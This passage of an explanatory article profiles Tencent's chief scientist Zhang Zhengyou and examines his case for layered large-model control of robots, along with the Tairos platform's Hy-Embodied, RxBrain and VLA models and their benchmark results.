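# Zhang Zhengyou on large models in robotics and Tencent's Tairos platform

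## Zhang Zhengyou, his laboratory and the basic terms of robot control

Zhang Zhengyou is a Chinese computer scientist who works on computer vision and robotics. He is chief scientist of Tencent, the Chinese company behind the messaging service WeChat, and director of its robotics laboratory, Robotics X. He argues that large models (neural networks trained on very large collections of text, images or other data) should control robots in layers, with one model to interpret the scene and plan the task and another to turn the plan into movement. In July 2025 his laboratory launched Tairos, a platform that supplies such models and tools to robot makers, and in July 2026 it released a new set of models for the platform.

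### Zhang's career

Zhang holds a doctorate from the University of Paris-Sud and spent two decades at Microsoft before he joined Tencent, according to The Wire China's *Zhang Zhengyou 张正友*. His best-known work, on camera calibration, dates from his Microsoft years. Calibration finds the numbers, such as focal length and lens distortion, that link a point in the physical world to a pixel in a camera's image. Software can then use them to take real measurements from flat pictures.

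Reliable camera calibration used to require an expensive object, usually two or three flat surfaces at right angles with precisely known geometry. Zhang (1998), in *A Flexible New Technique for Camera Calibration*, replaced it with a laser-printed pattern stuck to something flat, such as a hard book cover. The user photographs the pattern from a few angles, moving either the pattern or the camera by hand, without recording the movement. Software then finds the pattern's corners in each picture. Because the pattern is flat and its dimensions are known, each picture yields two equations about the camera's internal settings. There are five such settings, so three pictures are enough (or two, assuming the image axes are exactly perpendicular). Finally, the software adjusts all the estimates together, including lens distortion, to bring the predicted corners as close as possible to the observed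 ones. In simulations with three pictures and half a pixel of noise, the error in the focal-length terms stayed below 0.3%.

A separate paper that Zhang published on the method in 1999 won the Helmholtz Test of Time Award at a leading computer vision conference in 2013, according to a biography from GRASP Lab, a robotics laboratory at the University of Pennsylvania. The method also matters for robots, because a robot grasping an object needs to know the object's position in centimetres, while a camera image shows it only in pixels.

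Tencent announced Robotics X in 2018 before naming anyone to run it. On the same day, the Chinese press reported that Zhang had resigned from Microsoft and would probably join, according to Zhao's *Tencent Establishes Robotics X Lab, Mapping out Plan for Tencent AI Lab*. He did join and has led the laboratory from the start. Tencent later made him its first researcher at level 17, the top of its technical ranks, according to Tencent Tech's *Tencent’s First T17 Scientist*. In 2023 he was also running the company's general AI laboratory, according to Greater Bay Area Science Forum's *Zhang Zhengyou* (2023). Tencent (2026) now lists him as chief scientist, director of Robotics X and director of Futian Laboratory, which launched Tairos jointly with Robotics X.

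### What Robotics X built before Tairos

The laboratory's early machines were mostly exercises in balance and walking. The first robot it built entirely by itself was a riderless bicycle, which KrASIA's *JD and Tencent want to power robots, not build them* (2025) dates to 2018. The public first saw it in November 2020, when Huanqiu's *机器狗走梅花桩* (2020) described how it stays upright. When moving, it steers its front wheel, as a cyclist does. When it is stationary, a motor spins a heavy wheel on the frame. Because angular momentum is conserved, speeding up that wheel in one direction pushes the frame in the other.

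Tencent showed a robot dog called Jamoca on the same day. Jamoca walked across "plum blossom poles", a row of posts of uneven height on which kung fu students practise. It placed its feet within a centimetre of each post's centre. Its cameras located the posts, a planner computed the route in about ten milliseconds, and a controller adjusted the forces in the legs a thousand times a second. The laboratory was therefore already running planning and movement at different speeds years before it had large models to do either.

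Max followed in March 2021. It is a robot dog that can run and jump on its legs or roll on wheels at up to 25 km/h, and Tencent developed both its hardware and its software, according to CnTechPost's *Tencent unveils Max, its first in-house developed quadruped robot* (2021). Another robot, Ollie, balanced on two wheeled legs and could prop itself on its tail to hold up an arm that carried coffee, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Tencent’s New Wheeled Robot Flicks Its Tail To Do Backflips*. The TRX-Hand, a robotic hand from April 2023, has three fingers with eight independently controlled joints and sensors for vision, touch and force, and it can throw and catch objects, according to Pandaily's *Tencent Releases Self-Developed Robot TRX-Hand*.

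The laboratory made more use of machine learning when it retrained Max in June 2023. A neural network first learned patterns of movement from animal data and then learned by trial and error to use them on obstacles, according to Pandaily's *Tencent’s Robot Dog Max Can Now Imitate Real Dog After Upgrading*. In one test, two of the robot dogs played a chasing game around a flag. They had learned all their behaviour in simulation, and Tencent Tech reported that it worked on the real machines without further training. This pre-training was for movement and had nothing to do with following spoken requests.

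In November 2020, Zhang called movement one of a robot's most central and basic abilities, because it determines where the robot can go and what it can do there. That year he also proposed an "Integrated Physical-Digital World", a broad programme to combine AI with virtual reality and connected devices.

Zhang told Zheng in *Humanoid Robot Sector Awaits Its ‘iPhone Moment,’ Tencent Executive Says* that when the laboratory began, it was almost impossible to find a manufacturer that could produce humanoid hardware, so his team had to make both the hardware and the software. He says this changed in the second half of 2023, and that many companies have since appeared that sell robot dogs, humanoids, touch sensors and dexterous hands. He thinks Tencent now needs to work with them to get its technology out of the laboratory.

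The account holds up fairly well for humanoids and less well for other robots. Jamoca ran Tencent's software on a body from an outside supplier in 2020, so robot dogs, at least, were already for sale. The laboratory also kept building robots after the market filled up. TechNode's *Tencent Robotics X Lab reveals The Five, a hybrid home-help robot* (2024) describes one with wheeled legs, unveiled in September 2024. After 2023, however, Tencent could offer software for other companies' robots because there were now many of them.

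### One robot fetching one cup

The Chinese robotics industry calls this field embodied intelligence (or embodied AI), meaning intelligence in a machine that senses and acts on the physical world through a body. *Research Progress on Embodied Intelligent Robots*, a 2026 review from Xi'an Jiaotong University by Xu, Guo and colleagues, describes the machine's work as a loop of sensing, decision, planning, action and feedback. Suppose, for example, that someone on a sofa asks a robot to bring the blue cup from the kitchen table.

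Sensing comes first. Cameras supply colour images, a depth sensor measures the distance to each surface, and sensors in the joints track the arm's position. In the next step, understanding, the robot uses this data to identify the blue cup among the other objects, connects it with the words of the request and registers anything relevant, such as the fact that the cup is full.

Planning can mean task planning or motion planning. Task planning breaks the request into steps, such as going to the table, grasping the cup, lifting it, returning and handing it over. Motion planning works out how the body should carry out each step. Xu and colleagues divide motion planning into finding a path (a route through space that avoids collisions) and a trajectory (the same route as a smooth, timed sequence of joint angles that the arm can physically follow).

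Movement converts that trajectory into commands for the motors. Correction then deals with whatever goes wrong. If the cup starts to slip, the hand has to tighten within a fraction of a second. If somebody has taken the cup away, the robot needs a new plan.

Engineers designed a separate module for each of these stages in a machine like Jamoca. Large models can now take over several of the stages, and three kinds of model are relevant here.

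A *vision-language model* (VLM) takes images and text and answers in text. Given the camera picture and the request, it might reply that the blue cup is behind the kettle and that the robot should first drive to the left side of the table. A VLM is therefore used for understanding and task planning. Hao, Tang and Zheng (2026), in *Key challenges and technologies of embodied intelligence*, point out two weaknesses of general-purpose models. Their training data differ greatly from what a robot encounters, so they are poor at judging space, time and action in physical scenes. They also produce only coarse verbal instructions, such as "pick up the cup", which don't specify how far a motor should turn.

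A *vision-language-action model* (VLA) closes that gap by taking images and an instruction and outputting robot movements. The standard early example is RT-2, which Google DeepMind released in July 2023. Its developers started from a VLM, wrote robot actions as tokens, the units in which a language model reads and writes text, and trained the model on these together with images and text from the web. They hoped that general knowledge about cups would carry over to handling them. Its predecessor, RT-1, was trained only on robot demonstrations, and Hao and colleagues note that its grasp of language and images was weaker as a result. In the fetching task, a VLA receives an image of the cup, outputs the next small motion of the arm, and then receives a new image, so it covers movement and much of the correction.

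However, Hao and colleagues report that OpenVLA, an openly available VLA, almost always failed when the kitchen or objects were very unlike those in its training data, unless it was trained further.

A *world model* predicts how a scene will change, for instance after an action. Before the arm moves, it could predict that pushing the rim will tip the full cup over and that gripping the handle will not, so the robot could choose the handle. It is used between planning and movement to check candidate actions. The field has no agreed definition. Xu and colleagues describe one version, from the computer scientist Yann LeCun, that makes its predictions in a compressed, abstract description of the scene and ignores most visual detail. Fei-Fei Li's company World Labs, by contrast, generates explicit three-dimensional scenes that a user can move through. Xu and colleagues place the whole approach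 at the research stage.

### Layered and end-to-end control

There are two main ways to build a robot's software from such parts. An end-to-end model is a single model trained to turn sensor input directly into movement. It takes in the picture of the kitchen and the request and outputs arm motions, without producing a separate plan that people could read. A layered architecture uses separate models for understanding, planning and movement, each running at its own speed.

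Speed is easiest to compare through the *decision cycle*, the time between one output of a controlling model and the next. Hao and colleagues put mainstream VLAs at 3 to 15 outputs a second, while precise control calls for more than 100. RT-2, with 55 billion parameters, manages about 3, which is a decision cycle of a third of a second. A hand that moves at half a metre per second travels some 17 centimetres in that time, further than most cups are wide. (A model can output a whole run of movements at once to fill the gap, but then the robot carries them out without a fresh look.)

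Helix 02, from the American humanoid maker Figure AI, uses this layered approach. Xu and colleagues describe three levels. The slowest interprets the scene and the language and plans a sequence of behaviours. The second converts perception into targets for all the joints 200 times a second. The lowest runs 1,000 times a second and handles balance and contact, using a model trained on more than 1,000 hours of human movement. In the cup example, the robot can take longer to choose a cup while its ankles still receive a new command every millisecond.

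Layering also lets engineers train each level separately, which takes less data than teaching one model whole tasks. When the robot brings the wrong cup, they can check the plan to see whether the planner or the arm was at fault. An end-to-end model doesn't allow this check, and it needs a lot of expensive data from real robots, but it avoids losing information between levels. In a layered system, the plan may arrive late, errors may build up from one level to the next, and the lowest level has no information about what a cup is for. Xu and colleagues call the layered design the first choice for current commercial products and the end-to-end design a long-term direction that only a few leading companies can afford. They expect mixtures of the two.

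Hao and colleagues distinguish systems by what the upper layer passes to the lower one. Some pass a sentence ("grasp the cup by the handle"), which people can read but which omits most of what the camera saw. Others add a picture of the desired result, such as a hand around the handle, which is clearer but slower to produce. Helix and some others pass a list of numbers from inside the upper model. This is fast and lets engineers train both layers together, but nobody can read the numbers, so the system loses one advantage of layers, which is that people can inspect the plan.

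"VLA" and "end-to-end" also mean different things, although much of the industry treats them as synonyms. A VLA is end-to-end if it receives the whole request and controls the robot alone, but it can also be the lower part of a layered system, where a planner gives it one step at a time. Tencent's 2026 set contains both a VLM and a VLA, so you can't tell which design a product follows just because it includes a VLA.

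### Big brain and small brain

Chinese engineers call the two sides of this division *danao* and *xiaonao*. *Danao* (大脑, literally "big brain") is the software that interprets the scene and plans the task. *Xiaonao* (小脑, literally "small brain") is the ordinary Chinese word for the cerebellum, which coordinates movement in humans, and in robotics it means the software that turns a plan into continuous motion. In the fetching task, the big brain selects the blue cup and the order of the steps, and the small brain moves the arm and keeps the grip.

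Zhang did not coin the terms. Hao and colleagues use them as standard vocabulary and even sort training data into big-brain data (questions and answers about scenes, task plans) and small-brain data (recordings of joint positions and touch). Xu and colleagues define the layered design as one that separates the two brains and the end-to-end design as one that fuses them. The terms are equally common outside research. In a special issue on the World Robot Conference, China Electronics News (2025) reported Xu Xiaolan as saying that humanoids had gone in ten years from simple limb control to a clever big brain, an agile small brain and nimble limbs.

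The border between "brain" and "small brain" has moved. When Tencent presented the robot dog Jamoca in 2020, the "brain" its laboratory had given it was software for locating posts, choosing footholds and controlling the legs. Most of that software would now count as small brain.

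## Why Zhang wants large models arranged in layers

At the World Artificial Intelligence Conference (WAIC) in Shanghai in July 2026, Zhang gave three reasons for arranging large models in layers. He said that today's best AI lacks a working connection with the physical world, that different parts of robot control run at very different speeds, and that a layered design resembles the human brain and will therefore last. His argument depends mostly on the difference in speeds.

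### The brain in a vat

Zhang called the cleverest AI of today a brain in a vat in a speech at Tencent's forum, according to Yangcheng Evening News's *2026WAIC丨让具身智能听懂人，腾讯一次发布三大具身基座模型* (2026). The phrase comes from a philosophical thought experiment in which a computer feeds artificial signals to a brain kept alive in a vat, so the brain cannot tell whether the world it experiences exists. Zhang used it instead to argue that AI is good at logical reasoning, writing and answering questions but has no closed loop with the physical world, in which a system acts, senses the result and uses it to choose the next action. Such a model may not really understand where objects are or what a robot can do with them, and it struggles to adjust while it acts. He described language as one way intelligence expresses itself, not the whole of cognition.

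Many Chinese researchers hold a similar view. *China's Embodied AI* (Hannas, Chang et al., 2025) cites Lu Cewu of Shanghai Jiao Tong University and Wang He of Peking University, who call the lack of physical interaction a bottleneck to human-level AI. It also quotes the American neuroscientist Max Riesenhuber, who says a language model has to infer what words mean from their relations to each other because it has no experience of the things they refer to. Hannas and colleagues add that language models reason poorly. Zhang's version is easier to defend because he grants that they reason well and objects only to what they lack physically.

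Even so, models trained mostly on the web seem to contain quite a lot of knowledge about the physical world. *π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot model from the American company Physical Intelligence. Its training data showed robots moving food from a fridge to a microwave but never the reverse. When the developers asked for the reverse, success depended on pictures of the desired next state of the scene. These pictures came from an image-generating model that got much of its knowledge from images and video on the web.

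The premise also doesn't particularly support layers. Robots may well need feedback from the world, but that doesn't settle how many models should process it. Zhang described Tencent's direction as a move from split modules to a whole closed loop, which could describe a single model just as well. *ACE-Brain-0.5* (2026) starts from much the same complaint and proposes one unified model. It finds end-to-end models weak at spatial reasoning, long-range planning and judging their own progress, but it also criticises systems that coordinate several specialist models for lacking a single shared one.

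### A stumble, in milliseconds

Zhang's main example is care for the elderly. Wei (2026), in *WAIC观察｜从展台到产线，具身智能还差几步*, quotes him as saying that a robot supporting an old person must not crush their bones. If the robot trips while touching someone, its limbs have to react quickly at the lowest level, and a VLA, which takes about 100 milliseconds per decision, is too slow. He said touch feedback takes about 1 millisecond and visual feedback at least 15. Yicai (2026), in *对话腾讯张正友*, gives about 30 milliseconds for vision from the same press interview, but the argument works with either figure. The two figures may come from cameras running at 60 and 30 frames a second, which deliver a picture every 17 and 33 milliseconds.

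The following example uses assumed numbers, not Zhang's, to show what these delays could mean. Suppose the person stumbles while the robot's hand is closing around their forearm at 0.2 metres per second, and every further millimetre of squeeze adds 5 newtons of force, roughly the weight of half a kilogram. If the hand keeps closing until the robot reacts, the results are as follows.

| Delay before the robot reacts | Hand travels | Added force |
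|---|---|---|
| 1 ms (touch) | 0.2 mm | 1 N |
| 15 ms (vision, lower figure) | 3 mm | 15 N |
| 30 ms (vision, higher figure) | 6 mm | 30 N |
| 100 ms (one VLA decision) | 20 mm | 100 N |

The last row corresponds to the weight of about ten kilograms pressing on a frail arm. The real delay varies, since a stumble may come just before or just after a new decision, and the motors also need time to stop.

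Letting a VLA output a run of movements at once doesn't make its reactions any faster. π0.7 produces 50 steps at a time and carries out 15 or 25 of them before it switches to a newer set. On robots that take 50 commands a second, it therefore bases its movements on a fresh look only every 0.3 to 0.5 seconds, in which time the hand in the illustration would travel 6 to 10 centimetres. (Its developers built it for jobs like folding laundry and making espresso, not for holding people.)

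World models make the problem worse. In *华为腾讯阿里都盯上的生意*, a commentary on the Chinese robot industry, Evin (2026) says one prediction takes from tens of milliseconds to more than a hundred. A robot may need several predictions to find a good action.

So a robot that holds people needs something fast underneath its large models. The evidence for this is good, but it is far from enough to justify the full layered architecture. The fast part doesn't have to be a large model, or even a learned one. π0.7 runs on top of a PD controller, a simple rule that pushes each joint towards its commanded position, harder the further away it is, and damps the motion so that the joint doesn't overshoot. Timing also gives no reason to separate perception from planning. Both can be slow compared with touch, so one large model could do both and send its decisions to the same fast controller.

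The argument also raises a problem for Tencent's own scheme. Yangcheng Evening News associates the company's VLA with the small brain, but a VLA is the kind of model that Zhang calls too slow to respond to a stumble. The small brain therefore needs a faster layer of its own, like the lowest of the three levels in Helix 02. Zhang seems aware of this, since he told reporters that much work remains to combine senses running at different rates with large models.

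In his example, a fast reaction can also be the wrong one. Whether the hand should tighten to catch the person or loosen to avoid hurting them depends on how frail they are and which way they are falling, and the slower layers hold that information. A controller that only maintains its commanded position will resist when the person's arm pushes against it, which may be the wrong response. One solution is for the upper layer to set limits in advance, such as a maximum grip force for this person, and for the lower layer to enforce them. This is still a layered design, but it works only if the right information reaches the lower layer before the person stumbles.

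### Whether the human brain is a good guide

Zhang expects the layered architecture to remain stable for a long time because, as Wei reports, he considers it close to the structure of the human brain. The models inside each layer will keep changing. He told Yicai that the technology has settled for language models but not for robots. The industry was excited about VLAs in 2025 and world models in 2026, but it has not agreed on how to build world models. Zhang criticizes VLAs for lacking world models' ability to predict.

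Human bodies have fast paths that bypass deliberation. *Neural Brain* (2025), a paper that draws on neuroscience to describe embodied agents, gives the example of a hand pulling back from a hot surface. A nerve signal from the foot needs tens of milliseconds to reach the brain and return, so local reflexes would be useful however quickly the brain could think. In a robot, by contrast, signals travel almost instantly, and most of the delay comes from the large model's computation. Layers will therefore last only as long as capable models remain much slower than touch. Going from 100 milliseconds to 1 would take a hundredfold speed-up, so the fast layer looks safe for now.

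Tencent's use of brain labels is another reason for caution. In 2025 it called its set of models SLAP3. Huanqiu lists the three types as a multimodal perception model, a planning model and a joint perception-action model. The first interprets sensor data, the second breaks a request into steps, and the third links sensing directly with movement. Tencent described its wider approach as a closed loop between sensing, learning, action and planning, whose English initials spell SLAP.

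The Chinese technology outlet 36Kr compared the 2025 models to the halves of a brain, with planning on the right and perception on the left. Tencent's wording in other coverage that year was plainer. Li (2025), in *2025WAIC丨腾讯AI应用全景图亮相,混元3D世界模型首发即开源*, reports that Zhang compared the whole platform to fitting robots with a "brain", and Huanqiu identifies the models only by function.

By July 2026 the left and right labels had switched, and accounts of the launch disagreed about where RxBrain, the model that reasons and plans, belonged. Yangcheng Evening News calls RxBrain the big brain, meaning the whole brain, and the new vision-language model the right brain. *A Summary of Tencent's Robot Brain Tairos*, notes by Towson, a consultant who attended the forum, calls RxBrain the left brain. Wei describes it as a high-speed bridge between left and right. Tencent's English statement instead calls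 RxBrain a reasoning engine and assigns perception to the vision-language model.

The 2026 labels explain very little, though they at least match the popular idea that the right half of the brain deals with images and space. Nobody could work out from "right brain" what a model takes in, what it puts out or how often. "Big brain" and "small brain" are more useful because they mark a difference in both speed and output.

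Others in the industry are less confident about the future than Zhang. Evin quotes Peng Zhihui, a co-founder of the robot maker AgiBot, who says that a new architecture may appear within two or three years and that nobody can easily predict the answer. Shen Yujun, chief scientist at Ant Group's robotics company, expects a new kind of model to replace VLAs. Neither contradicts Zhang outright, because he too expects the models to change. How easily his forecast could be proved wrong depends on what he means by a layer. If any fast controller under a large model counts, nearly every modern robot is layered and the forecast is hard to get wrong. A good enough end-to-end model could refute it if he means separate large models for perception, planning and movement.

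### What a single model gains

The main argument for end-to-end models is that layers lose information. Ai and colleagues point out that the instruction "open the fridge door" doesn't specify how the arm should grasp the handle, and that the look of a neatly folded T-shirt is hard to describe in words. In a single network, the part that produces movement can use everything the visual part has computed.

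The other advantage is that the parts can be trained together. During training, software compares the model's output with the correct movement, traces the error back through the network and adjusts each part according to its share in the mistake. If a robot keeps missing handles because it misjudges their angle, this correction can improve how the visual part estimates angles. When two separately trained models are linked by written sentences, the correction normally can't pass from one to the other, so the planner may never learn which details are needed to control the arm.

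In *When Multi-Robot Systems Meet Agentic AI*, Yan, Jia and Yang (2026) identify a related weakness. Layered systems are brittle because the high-level planner relies on noisy perception, incomplete memory and imperfect estimates of what the robot can do. SayCan, an early system, dealt with part of this problem by selecting steps based on what the robot could carry out. Newer planners also monitor the work and revise the next step when something goes wrong. Yan and colleagues still focus on the layered approach because its components are explicit.

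In practice, joint training is less complete than the argument implies. The VLA in π0.7 has about 5 billion parameters, with 4 billion in a vision-language model and 860 million in a part that generates movement. The movement part can read everything in the vision-language model, but the developers stop its training corrections from flowing back. The vision-language model still learns from robot movement because they train it separately to predict robot actions written as tokens, a method they describe as comparatively stable.

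### A hybrid that tests both ideas

π0.7 is hard to place on either side. When it runs with all its parts, a language model chooses the next step, such as picking up the peeler. A world model then draws what the robot's cameras should see a few seconds later, and the VLA turns the text and pictures into movement. The world model makes new pictures whenever the step changes, or after four seconds if it doesn't. Meanwhile the VLA keeps working with the latest ones available.

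During training, the developers randomly removed parts of this guidance, so the VLA can also work without them. This means they could run the same VLA with different amounts of guidance from the layer above, which comes close to a test of the two competing designs.

The robot needed little help with familiar jobs. When told only to take out the trash, it completed the whole task. The same general model also performed about as well as earlier versions that the company had tuned separately for making espresso, folding laundry and building boxes.

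The robot needed more help with long, unfamiliar jobs. Ai and colleagues say that simply asking it to cook a sweet potato in an air fryer would not work, since the job has several stages and can take up to five minutes. It could do such jobs when a person dictated each step. The developers then trained the upper language model on the dictated instructions, without collecting new movement data. On five new tasks, the robot then worked alone about as well as it had with a person coaching it. This is good evidence for Zhang's side, because teaching only the upper layer gave the robot new abilities.

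The pictures improved the robot's response to unusual requests, such as picking up whatever one would use to eat soup, but made little difference on short new tasks such as wiping headphones. They also helped when the developers had the model fold shirts with a pair of large industrial arms, for which no laundry data existed. The model succeeded 80% of the time, close to the 80.6% that ten experienced human operators managed when steering the same arms through the task for the first time.

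These results support the complaint that words alone lose information, and suggest that engineers can recover some of it by sending better messages between layers, without merging the models. Tencent's RxBrain takes a similar approach, describing each step in both words and images. Zhang told reporters that it clearly outperforms systems that use text alone or simply piece text and images together.

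π0.7 does not settle the matter, however. Its developers did not train a layered system and a single model on the same data and then compare them on the same tasks. Their data set is also so large that they find it hard to say which tasks are truly new to the model. And they made the upper language model by further training π0.7 itself, so its instructions were likely to suit the VLA below. Tencent wants to supply models for robots that other companies build, where the planner and the movement software may come from different developers and may fit together less well.

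## How the Tairos models work and what their tests show

Tencent's 2026 family of robot models, Hy-Embodied, includes a VLM that interprets scenes, a planner named RxBrain and a VLA that moves the robot. RxBrain and the VLA are both based on an earlier VLM, Hy-Embodied-0.5, while the new VLM uses a different language model. In its technical report on each model, Tencent mostly tests that model without the other two.

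### Interpreting the scene

*HY-Embodied-0.5* (2026) describes two sizes of the Tencent model of the same name. The small one has 4 billion parameters and uses 2 billion for each token, so that it can run on a robot's own computer. The large one has 407 billion and uses 32 billion. Heavy training on images tends to weaken a small model's language ability, so Tencent's engineers gave the small version separate parameters for images and text. It beat models of similar size on 16 of 22 benchmarks. The large version averaged 67.0, against 63.6 for Google's Gemini 3.0 Pro.

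Its successor, presented in *Hy-Embodied-VLM-1.0* (2026), takes images or video and a question, and answers in text. The answer can include coordinates, such as the point where a mug should be held or a path for the gripper. The network contains many alternative blocks but uses only a few for each token, so about 3 billion parameters are active at a time.

Part of the training is reinforcement learning, in which the model tries answers and software scores them. For a box around an object, the score is the area the model's box shares with the correct one, divided by the total area the two cover together. For a point, it is 1 − *d*/200, where *d* is the distance from the correct point, so a miss by 50 units scores 0.75 and a miss by 200 or more scores 0. Multiple-choice answers are marked right or wrong. The developers found that short, decisive answers work better for precise measurement,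 while longer reasoning helps with choices and plans. They therefore trained two specialist copies and merged their parameters.

They tested the result on 38 benchmarks. The table gives average scores out of 100.

| What the benchmarks cover | Number | New VLM | Best rival of similar size | Earlier small model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The current scene | 23 | 68.6 | 63.7 (Qwen3.6-A3B) | 62.6 |
| Single actions and their effects | 8 | 64.1 | 58.8 (Embodied-R1.5) | 50.3 |
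| Long plans and recovery from failure | 7 | 57.4 | 55.9 (Qwen3.6-A3B) | 47.1 |
| All | 38 | 65.6 | 61.2 (Qwen3.6-A3B) | 57.2 |

The new VLM came first on 19 benchmarks and second on another 11. Tencent's headline 8.4% improvement over the earlier small model is a gain of 8.4 percentage points, or roughly 15% in relative terms.

Nearly half of the average lead over Qwen3.6-A3B, a general-purpose model from Alibaba, comes from just two benchmarks, one on pointing at things and one on finding the part of an object that serves a given use. On long plans and recovery, the lead is only about a point and a half. Tencent's engineers ran the rival models themselves, and one of the benchmarks is their own. They let Qwen and the Tencent models reason at length before answering. The two other rivals answered directly, one because it has no reasoning mode and the other because reasoning made its answers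 worse.

Answering questions about pictures is different from acting, so the developers also had the model navigate simulated buildings. Given a written route, it stopped within three metres of the goal in 57.9% of attempts, compared with 57.5% for the best rival. Given only the name of an object to find, it succeeded in 38.3% of attempts, compared with 36.1% for Qwen. Both leads are small, though the second comparison is fairer because all the models used the same mapping software.

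### Planning in words and pictures

Zhang complains that VLAs cannot predict the results of their actions. World models can, but they are usually weaker at reasoning about a task and its constraints. Tencent's RxBrain, a 6.2-billion-parameter model, is an attempt to combine both abilities. Zhang is the corresponding author of its report, *RxBrain* (2026).

RxBrain takes a request and pictures of the scene as input. It writes the first step, then produces a marker that switches it from writing to drawing, and draws the scene as it should look once the step is finished. It then takes that drawing as input, as if it were a new camera picture, and writes the next step.

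In one test, the robot had to grasp a blue cloth by its right edge, drag it to the left and let go. RxBrain divided the job into those three steps and paired each with a picture. The cloth in the pictures changed shape much as it did in the real recording, and the pictures also showed how far it should move and how it should lie afterwards. A rival system, which combined a small Qwen language model with a separate image editor, tended to repeat a generic instruction while its pictures drifted from the scene.

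The developers scored 540 such plans on their own benchmark, with OpenAI's GPT-5.5 as the main judge. A quarter of the score depends on whether each written step makes sense, and another quarter on whether each picture shows the right result. RxBrain scored 0.68 out of 1. Cosmos3-Nano, a model from the chipmaker Nvidia, scored 0.52, and the Qwen pair scored 0.43.

These competing models were not built for the task, so the developers had to adapt them to make plans. The test recordings were new to RxBrain but came from the same collections as its training data. The breakdown of RxBrain's own score is more useful, with 0.78 for its written steps and only 0.52 for its pictures. The overall score fell from 0.69 for two-step plans to 0.55 for eight-step plans, because each faulty picture becomes the starting point for the next step.

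RxBrain did worse on the benchmark's questions about robot scenes, scoring 72.7% overall, against 78.1% for Qwen3.5-4B, a smaller general model. It was the best at judging whether a task had succeeded, but on questions about recovering from errors, which a planner needs to do well, it got 72.7% while several rivals got 96% or 97%.

Zhang's claim that RxBrain outperforms systems that piece text and images together therefore has some support, at least in comparison with one fairly weak system of that kind. His claim about text-only systems has less support, because the developers did not test whether a robot does better with RxBrain's illustrated plans than with the same plans in words alone.

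### Generating movement

The VLA receives images from several cameras, an instruction and the current position of the robot's hands. It outputs a sequence of 50 small movements, which lasts one second on the real robots. *Hy-Embodied-0.5-VLA* (2026) describes the model as the small Hy-Embodied-0.5 with an added movement generator of 370 million parameters.

The generator uses *flow matching*, a method that turns random numbers into a plausible movement in small steps. In training, the software mixes a recorded movement *A* with random noise *ε* to get *τA* + (1 − *τ*)*ε*, where *τ* runs from 0 (pure noise) to 1 (the real movement). From this mixture, the network learns to predict the direction from the noise to the movement, *A* − *ε*. On the robot, where there is no recorded movement, the generator starts from pure noise and takes ten steps, each a tenth of the way, predicting a new direction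 before each one.

As a simplified example, suppose the correct movement is 10 millimetres to the right and the random starting value is −6. The correct direction is +16, so each step adds 1.6 and the tenth step reaches 10. A real run contains 50 movements for each hand, including rotation and grip, and the network adjusts all these numbers together.

The VLA specifies where each hand should go relative to where it is now. Separate software then works out the joint angles for the particular robot, so the same model can drive differently built arms. While the robot carries out one run of movements, the VLA computes the next. The software drops the part of the new run that is already out of date and joins the rest to the current motion with a smooth curve to prevent jerks.

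On RoboTwin 2.0, a set of 50 simulated two-armed tasks, the VLA succeeded in 90.9% of attempts, and in 90.1% when the surroundings varied at random. The best rival, JoyAI-RA, reached 90.5% and 89.3%, and Physical Intelligence's π0.5 reached 82.7% and 76.8%, all according to their own developers. Despite its high average, the VLA hung up a mug in only 37% of attempts and turned a switch in 50%.

Tencent's first VLA tests on real robots used only 20 trials per task, so a single failure moves a score by five percentage points. An earlier version of the model hung up a mug in 75% of trials, compared with 50% for π0.5. Both models scored 85% on packing a plug. On stacking tableware, Tencent's model scored 80% and π0.5 scored 85%.

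The later tests are much more solid. A two-armed robot had to insert bottles into holders, cap a pen, plug in a USB connector and zip up a pen case. The developers improved one version of the VLA over three rounds of practice. An operator watched the robot and stopped it when it went wrong. The system moved the robot back to an earlier position, and the operator steered it through the correct movement. The developers then trained the model to favour the correction and avoid the failed attempt.

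They compared this with two other ways of learning from mistakes. DAgger, an older method, uses only the corrections. Physical Intelligence's π0.6* also uses the failures, but it labels movements as good or bad instead of pushing the model away from the bad ones. Each figure averages three training runs with 100 trials apiece.

| Task | DAgger | π0.6* method | Tencent's method |
|---|---|---|---|
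| Insert bottles | 93% | 95% | 99% |
| Cap a pen | 88% | 95% | 99% |
| Plug in USB | 86% | 95% | 98% |

Tencent's method also had the highest success rate on the pen case, where it averaged 37 seconds, compared with 55 for DAgger. These results are good evidence for the training method, but they don't show that the VLA beats other companies' models, because all three methods started from Tencent's own model.

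### How much teleoperation the models still need

Zhang expects robots to need less teleoperation data, which is recorded while a person steers a robot. Tencent already collects some of its training data without robots. It first trained the VLA on more than 10,000 hours of data from people doing 70 kinds of task with grippers attached to their fingers, while a motion-capture system tracked the grippers to within a millimetre.

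RxBrain's training video includes about 17,300 hours that its developers class as real-robot data, 17,500 from handheld grippers, 14,100 of people filmed from their own point of view and 1,300 from simulation. Some 9,000 of the hours classed as real-robot data also came from a handheld gripper, so that figure overstates the robots' share.

The best support for Zhang's expectation is a test on two robots that nobody had steered to collect training data. One put a hair tie into a compartment barely larger than the tie, and the other, a humanoid, cleared paper cups off a table. The developers trained the VLA for these tasks on only 1.2 and 1.5 hours of handheld demonstrations. The VLA succeeded markedly more often than π0 and π0.5, which had the same task data.

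The developers still used teleoperation, however, to collect 300 demonstrations for each of four other tasks, and the success rates of 98% and 99% in the table depend on an operator taking over from the robot. The 10,000 hours added only 0.7 percentage points in simulation, though the developers report a larger benefit on real robots at delicate moments such as gripping a zip. Handheld data seems able to replace much of the teleoperation that teaches general skill, but less of the teleoperation that makes a robot reliable at a particular job.

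### An outside test

All the results so far come from Tencent. So does *AIRIS* (2026), a benchmark of how well models handle social situations, although it covers 45 models from many companies. Zhou, Wu and colleagues, all from Robotics X, wrote its 8,000 questions about first-person videos of people dealing with each other. Hy-Embodied-VLM-1.0 had the highest score of any model for choosing a reaction, 0.688 out of 1. When it had to get every part of the reaction right, including whether to step in and exactly what to do, it scored 0.028, below even Hy-Embodied-0.5 at 0.065.

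No model exceeded 0.147 on that stricter measure. Several near the top seem to have ranked high by making almost the same choice every time, so the ranking means little. Still, 0.028 is very low for a robot meant to work around people. Overall, the Tencent model scored 0.599 and Qwen3.6-A3B 0.650, which reverses their order on the 38 benchmarks. To their credit, Zhou and colleagues published results unfavorable to their own laboratory.

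The only test in this section from outside Tencent went badly. In *TARSphere*, Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026) from Zhejiang and Fudan universities had eight models direct a simulated humanoid in homes and commercial buildings. The robot had to inspect something and report back, or fetch an object and deliver it, sometimes while people changed their minds or blocked the way. The models chose from a set of skills, such as walking to a place or grasping an object, and separate controllers carried out the chosen skills.

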